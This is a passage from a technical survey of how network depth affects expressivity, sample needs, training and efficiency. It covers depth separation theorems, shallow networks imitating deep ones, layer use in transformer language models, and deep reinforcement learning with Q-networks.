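Depth alone was not enough to learn the task from few examples. Without correlations between pairs and classes, deep networks matched to the tree still performed close to chance after training on over 90% of all possible inputs. This version of the task includes parity as a special case. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when training barely changed their hidden features.

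For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each feature. With ten classes, the formula gives 1,250 to 33,750 examples, similar to what modern networks need. They did not measure these values in photographs, so the agreement is only weak evidence that real images have this structure.

### Limiting the size of the weights

If the number of neurons can be unlimited, a network's complexity has to be measured some other way. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) uses the size of the weights. For tree-structured and similar target functions, it derives bounds on the number of training examples needed. These bounds avoid the curse of dimensionality, even when a network has far more parameters than examples.

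Limiting the size of the weights can also reveal a difference between networks with one and two hidden layers. In *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024) study learners that can use any number of neurons but must balance training error against the sum of the squared weights. Each input is a pair of points x and x′ on the unit sphere in d dimensions, as in Daniely's separation. The target function applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles to √d x·x′ when this number is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise.

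A network with two hidden layers can reach an average squared error of ε with on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples. With one hidden layer, the expected error stays above 0.0001 if there are fewer than 2^(cd) examples, for some constant c > 0, no matter how the learner balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small.

The proof compares how large the weights must be to fit the examples with how large they must be to represent the target. A network with one hidden layer can fit n examples exactly with a sum of squared weights of order n^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is close to n when d is large, but it needs exponentially large weights to approximate the target. Until n is exponential, a learning rule that favours small weights therefore produces a function that fits the examples but is wrong elsewhere. A network with two hidden layers can represent the target closely with a sum of squared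 weights of order d^(5/2), so the same rule keeps the sum within that limit. Networks within the limit need only polynomially many examples to generalise.

The reverse cannot happen in this setting, because two hidden layers need only polynomially many examples to learn anything that one hidden layer can learn from polynomially many. But the numbers are far from practical. For d = 10, the factor d¹⁵ is 10¹⁵. A network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of about 0.23, so an error of 0.0001 would be excellent for most purposes. Parkinson and colleagues expect that better proofs could improve both bounds. Their theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best trade-off, which gradient descent may not do.

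Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, measure weights differently. For a ReLU network with suitably scaled first-layer weights, they multiply the absolute values of the later weights along each path to the output and add up the products. The norm of a function is the smallest total with which networks can represent it or approximate it arbitrarily closely. For functions with norm at most 1, the capacity bound is proportional to

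√((L ln 2 + ln(d + 1))/n),

whatever the width. With 100 inputs, going from one hidden layer to 19 only triples the number of examples needed for the same bound.

The sawtooth g₁₀ is complicated by this measure. It takes only 20 neurons in ten hidden layers, but its norm is at least 1,023 × 1,024, or about a million, at every depth. More generally, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that for ReLU networks with one input, extra layers can reduce a function's norm by at most half. The sawtooth therefore shows that depth can save many neurons while barely improving a norm-based sample bound.

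The sum of squared weights can understate how much a deep network scales up its input. Doubling every weight in a network with ten layers of weights and no biases multiplies its output by 1,024 but the sum of squares by only 4. Nakhleh and Nowak argue that many depth separations, including those of Parkinson and colleagues, rely on this compounding. That claim is too broad for comparisons between one and two hidden layers, because their own inequality limits the norm of a network with two hidden layers and a sum of squares S to (S/3)^(3/2). Two hidden layers can therefore still closely approximate the target of Parkinson and colleagues with a polynomial norm, while one hidden layer needs an exponential norm.

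Another example is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). With two or more inputs, its norm is infinite for one hidden layer but finite for two. It is an open question whether any function's norm is infinite for two hidden layers but finite for three.

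## At equal size, do deeper trained networks do better?

Adding a layer to a network normally adds weights, so a deeper network may do better just because it is larger. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers have to make the layers narrower as they add more of them, or hold the amount of computation fixed. Even then, the measured error combines approximation, estimation and optimisation error. Experiments that train one network to imitate another come closest to testing expressivity alone.

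### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana (2013) trained deep networks on a task, then trained shallow networks to reproduce the scores that the deep ones computed for each class before converting them to probabilities. These scores carry more information than a correct label because they also rank the wrong classes.

If the student succeeds, some shallow network of that size computes nearly the same function as the teacher on the relevant inputs. If a shallow network of the same size does worse when trained on the labels in the ordinary way, the cause must then be the limited data or the training method, not a lack of expressivity. If the student fails, the result is harder to interpret, because good weights may exist that training did not find.

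In the main test, networks had to identify the sounds in TIMIT, a set of speech recordings. The teacher averaged the scores of nine convolutional networks.

| Network | Parameters | Trained on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 8,000 neurons | 12 million | labels | 23.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 | 12 million | labels | 21.9% |
| One hidden layer of 8,000 neurons | 12 million | teacher's scores | 21.6% |
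| One convolutional layer and three hidden layers of 2,000 | 13 million | labels | 19.5% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 neurons | 180 million | teacher's scores | 20.0% |
| Teacher | 125 million | labels | 18.5% |

At 12 million parameters, the shallow student did slightly better than the network with three hidden layers, so a lack of expressivity didn't cause the shallow network's higher error with ordinary training. A deep student of the same size might have learned even more from the teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that depth is useless. The shallow student needed about 14 times as many parameters to come close to the convolutional network.

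On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best student had an error of 14.2%, against 12.0% for a single deep network. According to *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016), that student also needed a convolutional layer and was about 30 times as large as the deep network. Urban and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger teacher, which classified 93.8% of the test images correctly, and with students similar in size to the individual deep networks. For each type of student, they searched automatically for the best layer widths and training settings. The table gives the students' accuracy at three sizes. The convolutional students also have one ordinary hidden layer.

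| Student | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 2 hidden layers | 66.2% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, made the largest difference. Without it, a second hidden layer added about four points of accuracy at the larger sizes, and five layers did worse than two. Depth clearly helped the convolutional students. The smallest one with two convolutional layers was slightly more accurate than the largest with one, although the latter had 30 times as many parameters.

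This fits the theorem about targets built from small parts, but it does not establish a lower bound for shallow networks, because training may have missed better weights. We also can't tell a polynomial gap from an exponential one using sizes that differ by a factor of 30.

Part of the advantage of depth also came from easier training. Among networks with 10 million parameters, going from one convolutional layer to four raised accuracy by 7.2 points (from 84.6% to 91.8%) when the networks were trained on the labels, but by 5.3 points when they were trained as students. Imitation therefore reduced the gap by about a quarter. Expressivity can't explain that reduction, because the training method doesn't change which functions a network can represent.

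### Language models of equal size

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, differ from the networks in the theorems because they process a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention. Attention lets each position collect information from other positions, with weights that depend on the input. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and a feedforward network with one hidden layer, and both add their results to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream. A transformer's depth is its number of transformer layers.

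In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters respectively. Within each family, they added layers and narrowed the feedforward part to keep the parameter count constant. They measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

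The one-layer model's perplexity was 1.59 times that of the best model in the smallest family and 1.99 times in the largest. Most of the improvement came from the first few layers. The best depth was 5 layers in the smallest family, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest, and even deeper models did slightly worse. The comparison is confounded because only the feedforward part became narrower as depth increased, so each added layer also moved parameters into attention, and the one-layer model had only a single attention step.

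Petty and colleagues also tested whether the models could combine familiar elements in new ways. In one task, a model translates sentences into a formal notation, including sentences where "hedgehog" is the object of a verb, though it appeared only as a subject in training. Deeper models did better, even when compared at points in training where their perplexity was equal. But accuracy stopped rising after four to six layers on this task and after two to four on two others. Extra layers hardly helped with new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in the training examples, where one might expect depth to matter most.

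In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and 3 to 80 layers, each on 350 billion tokens. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the deeper models reached a lower loss. Among models with about a billion parameters, accuracy on standard tests was higher with 18 layers than with 8, and higher still with 36.

Experiments from 2026 mostly agree that very shallow models do badly, but they disagree about how far to go:

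- The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares 36 layers with 9 wider ones at 1.01 billion parameters and finds the deeper model consistently better. It does not establish where the benefit ends.
- *Loopback Transformer* (2026) varies depth from 16 to 64 layers. The standard transformer was best at 24. At 64 layers its loss was higher by 0.076 with 374 million parameters and by 0.035 with 778 million, which corresponds to about 8% and 4% more perplexity.
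- *Falcon Perception* (2026), on a model for images and text, reports nearly equal scores for 20 layers (53.2) and 42 layers (54.0). A 54-layer model scored only 50.0, less than one with 72 layers, so not all of these differences follow a smooth trend with depth.
- *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports a loss of 2.298 for 32 layers and 2.417 for 64 narrower ones at about 7 billion parameters. It concludes that the extra parameters in the deeper model are not learning, but a higher loss could equally mean that the deeper model needed different training settings.

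| Study | Parameters | Layers compared | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty and colleagues | 41 million | 1 and more | 5 |
| Petty and colleagues | 374 million | 1 and more | 24 |
| *Falcon Perception* | about 300 million | up to 72 | 42, with 20 close behind |
| *Loopback Transformer* | 374 and 778 million | 16 to 64 | 24 |
| McLeish and colleagues | about 1 billion | 8, 18, 36 | 36 |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 1.01 billion | 9, 36 | 36 |
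| *The Depth Delusion* | about 7 billion | 32, 64 | 32 |

At equal size, a transformer improves a lot with its first few layers and only a little with later ones, and beyond some point adding layers makes it worse. Residual connections fixed the worst failures of very deep image networks, but they have not removed this limit.

*Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that models with 12 or 16 layers slightly outperformed a standard 24-layer model of equal size, which seems to favor shallower networks. But the feedforward part of each layer in the 12- and 16-layer models is itself several steps deep, so the design moves depth inside the layers as much as it removes it.

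These studies compare the loss of models of equal size, so they do not test the exponential separations in the theorems, which concern the sizes of networks with equal error. If a one-layer model has twice the perplexity of a deeper model of the same size, it might need three times as many parameters to match the deeper model, or a million times as many, and the difference in perplexity does not show which.

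### What the later layers do

A second kind of experiment looks inside trained models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied mainly Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 80 layers. It measured how much each layer adds to the residual stream relative to the stream's current size. This ratio fell sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

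They then skipped one layer at a time while the model worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, and almost none on the predictions for later tokens. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The second half therefore seems to adjust the probabilities of the next token without producing intermediate results for other layers to use.

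Csordás and colleagues found that models do not rely more on late layers for questions that require more steps of reasoning or for harder mathematics problems. They should if they solve problems step by step across their layers. Csordás and colleagues also tried to predict the internal state of a model with 14 billion parameters from that of a related one with 1.5 billion, using only linear maps. Layers at the same relative position matched best, so the larger model appears to spread a similar computation over more layers.

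The evidence on harder problems is mixed. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples per difficulty level. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tests models on chains of family relationships, such as the brother of someone's mother, and finds that pretrained models generally use more layers to combine information when the chain is longer. The effect is clearer after training on the task itself. Csordás and colleagues also saw deeper computation for later steps in small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics, so the architecture allows this use of depth, even if ordinary training on text does little to produce it.

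Other work supports the picture of gradual refinement. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the predictions readable from early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace as they take in more context. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar concentration of useful computation in some layers across 26 protein models. According to *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), most layers of language models make small, similar corrections, and the part of the loss that depends on depth is roughly proportional to 1/depth. Each further layer of Yarotsky's network for x², by contrast, divides the error by four.

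The proofs of depth separation rely on each layer multiplying the effect of the previous ones. Removing one fold from the sawtooth g₁₀ leaves g₉, which has half as many teeth and differs from g₁₀ almost everywhere. But a transformer often works nearly as well after losing one late layer. Like the small number of linear pieces in trained ReLU networks, this suggests that these models' success does not come from exponential composition, though it doesn't show what transformers could compute with other weights. The studies used open-weight models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and the largest current models may differ.

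### Attempts to make later layers count

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness of late layers to how most language models use normalisation. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, computes a result and adds it to the residual stream, which keeps growing. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L after L layers. The fifth layer then adds a vector half as long as the stream, and the 65th adds one an eighth as long.

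Training could compensate by increasing the weights of later layers, but Csordás and colleagues note that most models use weight decay, which works against this.

To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether normalisation came before or after each layer's computation. When it came before, removing any single layer after the first usually reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas when it came after, the deeper layers mattered more than the early ones. This is good evidence that the network's design contributes to the problem, at least at that size.

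The fix proposed by Sun and colleagues, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l to slow the growth of the stream. They report that it lowers the loss for models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. It is less clear that it makes the later layers contribute more. If each layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, then by the calculation above the 65th layer adds a vector about 1/18 as long as the stream, compared with 1/8 without the scaling. Sun and colleagues argue that the unscaled stream in real models can grow much faster than √L, which would make the fix more useful.

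Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*) tested LayerNorm Scaling independently and found no improvement in the use of depth. They had more success with growing a model during training. The model starts with four layers, and they periodically copy four layers from around the middle and insert the copies there. At 1.7 billion parameters, the best grown model had the same loss on ordinary text as one trained at full depth from the start, but it scored 18.6 on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8 for the full-depth model. On a simple reasoning task, the ordinary model had reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Growing the model also made training about 29% faster.

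The finished models have the same size and architecture, so they can represent the same functions. The difference comes entirely from the weights that training finds.

Very deep models remain hard to train. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs at up to 512 layers, each at its best learning rate. Models that normalise after each layer failed to train at 192 layers or more. Models that normalise before each layer stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. LayerRoPE, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth. A lower loss shows that the extra layers are useful, but they could still be making small corrections instead of building on one another.

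### Problems that need more layers for longer inputs

Theorems about transformers usually concern how depth must grow with the length of the input. Suppose five cups stand in a row and we have a list of n instructions, each to swap two of the cups. Following the instructions one at a time takes n steps. A network can take fewer by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, as in the knockout tournament for the maximum. For 1,024 instructions, ten rounds are enough.

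In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that, for any regular language, a transformer with a single set of weights can recognise strings of every length n if a block of its layers repeats about log₂ n times. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading one symbol at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a similar result for deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected, a problem that underlies many chains of logical inference.

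If a standard conjecture holds, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot solve either problem for all input lengths. Threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can simulate such transformers, and researchers believe, but have not proved, that these circuits cannot track the cups. Under such conjectures, widening a fixed-depth transformer is a poor substitute for adding layers, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

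In practice, a fixed depth can still cover long inputs.

| Layers | Length of string | Points in the network of links |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 | 128 |
| 80 | 440,000 | 2.1 billion |

These are lengths that Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions can handle, and other weights might do better. By their figures, adding four layers doubles the length of the string, and adding two doubles the number of points. The constructions use an idealised form of attention that uses only the positions with the highest score.

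Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on regular languages that are hard in this sense, and found that the depth needed for successful training grew with log n as well. This experiment matches the theorems more closely than any other here, because it varies the same quantity as the proof and training finds solutions at about the predicted depth. But the tasks are artificial and have exact answers. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still describes linking such results to the behaviour of real models as a central challenge.

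### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can also gain depth by writing down its reasoning, which is called "chain of thought". Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so information that has passed through all the layers can start again at the first. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens before its answer can apply up to 3,200 layers in sequence while writing them, with no extra weights.

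For the five cups, the model can write the new order after each swap. Each step then takes only a small, fixed number of layers, but a list of 1,024 swaps takes 1,024 written steps instead of ten rounds inside the network. Merrill and Sabharwal prove, again under standard conjectures, that the number of written steps has to grow faster than log n.

The limits on transformers of fixed depth therefore apply to models that answer immediately, not to models that can write out as many intermediate steps as they need. Csordás and colleagues point out that writing steps out reduces the model's internal state to discrete symbols, which loses information. But written steps have the advantage that training data can contain them. In the parity experiment of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the network learned quickly with labels for intermediate results and did not learn without them.

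### The cost of waiting for each layer

The neurons in one layer do not depend on one another, so a computer can calculate them in parallel, but it has to calculate the layers in order because each uses the output of the one before it. In Ba and Caruana's experiments, the deep networks usually took 8 to 12 hours to train, while shallow students of similar accuracy took one or two, even though some had more parameters. Petty and colleagues held the number of parameters constant and found that the time per training step grew linearly with depth.

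This can reverse the ranking of two models. In the Gemstones experiments, deeper models had lower loss for a given number of arithmetic operations, but wider ones had lower loss for a given number of processor-hours. McLeish and colleagues attribute this partly to their software, which splits each layer across many processors. Another method, pipeline parallelism, places different layers on different processors, which work on different examples at the same time. This keeps more of the hardware busy, though each input still has to pass through every layer in turn.

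At equal size, deeper networks also need more memory to train. The number of parameters grows like L·h² for L layers of width h, while the number of intermediate results stored during training grows like L·h. A model with four times as many layers but the same number of parameters is therefore half as wide and stores twice as many intermediate results. The 36-layer model in the *Index SLM Technical Report* has this disadvantage relative to its 9-layer counterpart.

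Petty and colleagues note that a shallower model can also train on more text in the same processor time. The most useful depth in practice can therefore be lower than the depth that gives the lowest loss at a given size.

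## Do these results justify deep reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make decisions by trial and error instead of from a list of correct answers. Deep reinforcement learning uses deep networks for this, and courses often justify that choice with the theorems on universality and depth. Those theorems are only part of the argument, because the rest depends on training, which is harder in reinforcement learning than with a fixed set of examples.

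### Policies, values and large state spaces

At each step, the program, or agent, observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one earns, weighting a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

The optimal value function V gives the largest total the agent can collect from each state. The optimal Q-function gives the total for taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards:

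Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′),

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Together these form the Bellman equation. An agent that knows Q only has to pick the action with the highest value.

*Artificial Intelligence Methods in Control* (Grüne, 2026) gives an example with six cells in two rows of three. The agent moves between neighbouring cells and earns 100 for entering the top right cell, where it then stays. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two cells next to the target have value 100, the next two have value 90, and the last has value 81. To find these values, value iteration starts with zero everywhere and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. The first round produces the 100s, the second the 90s and the third the 81.

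The Q-function for this problem is a table with 20 entries, one for each of four moves from each of five cells. Such a table is impossible for problems with very many states. The course slides *Deep Neural Networks* (Poupart, 2018) give the examples of Go, with up to 3³⁶¹ board positions, and Atari games, where a single screen has 210 × 160 × 3 = 100,800 pixel values. Even a pendulum balanced on a cart, whose state is four real numbers, needs a table with 10⁸ rows if each number is rounded to one of 100 values. The agent will never visit most of these states, so it has to estimate their values from the ones it has visited.

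### The argument in teaching material

Poupart lists the policy, the value function and the Q-function as the functions to approximate, then states that a network with one hidden layer can approximate "any function arbitrarily closely". The slide on deep networks lists "high expressivity" as their advantage and training and overfitting as open challenges. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto also state that a network with one hidden layer is a universal approximator, then add that complex tasks may require many layers of abstraction. Grüne is more cautious. His notes cover universality, then better results for compositional functions, then training, and he asks when deep reinforcement learning can overcome the curse of dimensionality.

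| Step in the argument | What supports it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A table is too large | counting the states | none |
| Some network approximates the optimal Q-function | universal approximation theorem | Q is continuous, and the region is compact |
| A deep network does so with far fewer neurons | depth separations, theorem on trees of small functions | Q has a suitable structure |
| Training a deep network produces a good policy | none of these theorems | |

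The second step also assumes that a good approximation of Q gives a good policy. This is true for uniform error. Suppose a network's values are within ε of the optimal ones everywhere. The action it ranks highest can then be worse than the best one by at most 2ε, because the network may overrate the first by ε and underrate the second by ε. The agent loses at most that much at every step, so its total loss is at most

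2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2ε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 this is 200ε, so the approximation has to be quite accurate to guarantee much.

A small average error does not guarantee that the agent will choose good actions, because it picks whichever action has the highest estimated value. If the network's estimates have a narrow spike at one bad action, the spike adds almost nothing to the average error, but the agent will choose that action every time.

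The third step requires a fact about the optimal Q-function that no theorem about networks can provide. The Q-function depends on the rewards and on the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state, and it can be complex even when the dynamics are simple.

### Simple dynamics with a complicated Q-function

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a problem whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1. They set n = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, and take n to be a whole number above 3. There are two actions:

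- Action 0 doubles s and drops the whole-number part.
- Action 1 does the same but adds 2⁻ⁿ before dropping the whole-number part.

The reward is 1 if s is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, and action 1 costs a fee of 2(γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ).

The problem is easiest to follow in binary. Doubling shifts the digits one place left and drops the first, and the reward equals the first digit. Action 1 also adds 1 to the n-th digit after the shift. For n = 4, take s = 0.6875, which is 0.10110 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. Three steps later, the digit that action 1 changed reaches the front and earns a reward of 1, which is worth 0.75⁴ = 0.316 at the time of the choice. This is more than the fee of 0.211, so action 1 is better here.

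If binary digit n + 1 of s is already 1, adding 1 turns it into 0 and carries. At best, this moves a reward one step earlier, which is worth only half the fee. The optimal policy therefore takes action 1 exactly when that digit is 0. The digit alternates over 2ⁿ⁺¹ equal intervals as s goes from 0 to 1, so the policy has 2ⁿ⁺¹ pieces. That is 32 pieces for n = 4, and 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, for n = 100, which corresponds to the common choice γ = 0.99. In both cases, the dynamics have at most three pieces for each action.

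Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise-linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward needs a number of pieces exponential in n. A network with a fixed number of layers and width polynomial in n therefore cannot reach that threshold.

A deep network can represent this policy with few neurons, because it alternates in the same way as Telgarsky's sawtooth. If gₖ is again the hat function composed with itself k times, then

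gₙ₊₂(s/2 + 2^(−n−3))

is above 1/2 where action 1 is optimal and below 1/2 where action 0 is, so 2n + 4 neurons are enough. For n = 100, that is 204 neurons in 102 hidden layers. This is the best case for the third step of the argument, since a reinforcement learning problem with very simple rules has an optimal policy that needs exponentially fewer neurons in a deep network.

This result is weak evidence about real agents. Malach and colleagues showed that gradient descent from an ordinary initialization gets almost no signal when labels alternate this quickly. Dong and colleagues tried a deep model that imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation and found it hard to train even on a toy problem. The optimal policy for n = 100 also depends on the 101st binary digit of the state, whereas a sensor accurate to six decimal places provides only about 20 binary digits.

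#### Planning with a learned model

An agent can learn the dynamics instead of representing the complicated policy. At each decision, it simulates possible sequences of k actions with the learned dynamics, adds up the rewards along each one, and uses an approximate Q-function only for the value of the final state. Dong and colleagues prove that planning this way is optimal in their problem with a Q-function of only 2^(n−k+1) pieces. For n = 20 and k = 10, that is 2,048 pieces, while the optimal policy itself has about two million.

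Planning thus replaces neurons with computation when choosing an action, since trying every sequence of ten actions means simulating 1,024 of them. It also requires an accurate model of the dynamics, because in this problem each step doubles any error in the state, making it 1,024 times as large after ten steps. The Q-function can also be simpler than the dynamics. Dong and colleagues note that the dynamics may include details that are hard to predict but have no effect on the reward.

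The paper tests how common the gap is on random problems with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the dynamics. With entirely random dynamics, 8.6% of 1,000 problems had an optimal policy with more than 100 pieces. With a generator designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7% had an optimal policy with more than 1,000 pieces.

On one of these problems, Dong and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a method that fits a network to the Q-function. Even with 16,384 neurons in its single hidden layer, the network did not find a near-optimal policy after a million trajectories. They attribute this to insufficient expressivity, but the network was large enough to represent a good policy. The optimal policy had only 765 pieces, and a shallow network with about 765 neurons can rank the two actions correctly almost everywhere. The optimal Q-function had about 40,000 pieces,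 too many for the network to fit exactly. The failure therefore came from trying to fit an unnecessarily complicated function, or from training. Planning three steps ahead with learned dynamics was enough for a near-optimal reward.

Planning four steps ahead also helped on simulated walking tasks, particularly with a humanoid body, but made little difference on simpler tasks. Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic task where a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal Q-function, and did not find one. On several robot tasks, a standard agent with enough data matched the best known performance, and planning only helped it reach that level sooner. These results suggest that a lack of expressivity is not the usual obstacle in practice.

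### Universality and regret bounds for Q-networks

Two papers from 2025 extend the universal approximation theorem to Q-networks. *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* (Qi, 2025) considers states that change continuously and partly at random. Such a state can move arbitrarily far, so Qi first finds a bounded region that it leaves only with a small probability δ. A residual network can then approximate the optimal Q-function on that region to within any ε. The proof assumes that the Q-function is continuous, which is false for the binary-digit problem. If the Q-function is known only to be continuous, the proof also gives no definite rate for how the network's size grows as ε shrinks.

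Qi also proves that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-function, but under much stronger assumptions. Exactly one setting of the weights must represent the optimal Q-function without error. Taken literally, this excludes ordinary networks, since swapping two neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not the function. Each update must also reduce the error on average. Qi describes checking these assumptions for deep networks as an open problem. The conference's plain-language summary of *Universal Approximation Theorem of Deep Q-Networks* describes the networks as powerful enough to "learn" the best moves however complicated the task is, but the approximation theorem shows only that the networks can represent those moves.

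*Universal Approximation Theorem for Deep Q-Learning via FBSDE System* (2025) approximates the whole sequence of functions that repeated use of the Bellman equation produces. This suggests that depth could help by letting successive layers carry out successive rounds of value iteration. Grüne proves that after k rounds the error is at most Mγᵏ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 and M = 1, values can reach 100, and the bound guarantees an error below 1 only after 459 rounds. But a trained network doesn't have to repeat these rounds, because it can store their result, which may be a simple function.

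*Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2022) includes data collection in its analysis. The agent usually follows its current estimates but explores with a small probability. The paper bounds the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode tends to zero.

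They prove this for networks with depth of order log T when the Q-function has a certain smoothness, and for networks with one hidden layer and width of order √T when the Q-function belongs to a class similar to Barron's. The second result shows that a guarantee of this kind does not require depth. Because the two results cover different functions, they do not show that either architecture is better.

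The guaranteed improvement is also slow. With one hidden layer, the bound on the average loss per episode after T episodes falls like T^(−1/(2K+4)). K is 1 for tasks with frequent, helpful rewards and can be as large as the length of an episode for tasks with rare ones. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many episodes when K = 1 and about 17 million times as many when K = 10.

Liu and colleagues remark that the five layers of the original DQN fit their theory because the network's width is 512 and log 512 is about 6. A bound "of order log T" leaves out a constant factor, so it cannot predict a specific number of layers. Their proof also assumes that the agent finds the best possible weights in every episode and trains on independent samples. Real agents take small gradient steps on data that their own recent behaviour produced.

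### Targets that move during training

An approximation theorem starts from a fixed target function, but an agent does not know the optimal Q-function. Most value-based methods therefore train Q(s, a) towards

r(s, a) + γ · (the largest current estimate Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′).

This is "bootstrapping", and methods that rely on it are known as temporal-difference methods. Every update to the network also changes the targets.

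Bootstrapping can fail even when the model can represent the correct values. Suppose a model with a single weight w values state A at w and state B at 2w. All rewards are zero and A always leads to B, so the correct weight is w = 0. If the agent trains only on the step from A to B with γ = 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 · 2w = 1.98w, which is farther from zero than the current estimate. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is more than 11,000 times its starting value. If the episode ends after B and the agent trains equally often on that final step, w shrinks toward zero instead. Success therefore depends on which steps the agent trains on as well as on what the model can represent.

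Taking the largest estimate adds an upward bias. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the largest estimate averages 1.54. Bootstrapping then passes this overestimate on to earlier states.

The data also change, because the agent's policy determines which states it visits. A low average error on the states visited under one policy does not ensure a low error on those visited under another. A bad policy may also never reach the states the agent needs to learn a better one, and adding neurons does not provide that missing data.

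#### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time on changing targets can become worse at fitting new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) reproduced this problem without reinforcement learning by training image classifiers of various depths on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks both fitted the data well. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, shallow networks partly recovered after each change, while the accuracy of deeper networks collapsed and their gradients shrank.

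The same happened on Atari games with PQN, a temporal-difference method. Only shallow networks achieved high scores. As depth increased, more neurons had outputs close to zero on all inputs, and the last hidden layer distinguished fewer kinds of state.

A lack of expressivity cannot explain this collapse. Creus Castanyer and colleagues prevented it in ordinary deep networks just by switching to an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss, which does not change the functions the network can represent. Sending the image features directly to every later layer also worked. An agent with both changes beat the original on 90% of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 83%. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) uses a different remedy, resetting neurons that have nearly stopped learning, and reports that the benefit persists as networks get deeper.

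These experiments show that the last step of the teaching argument can fail for deep networks in particular.

### From four layers to a thousand

For years, most agents that received numerical measurements instead of images used only two to five layers. Researchers who tried larger networks gained mostly from making them wider. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) cites earlier findings that width helps temporal-difference methods more than depth, so it varies only width, from 256 to 4,096.

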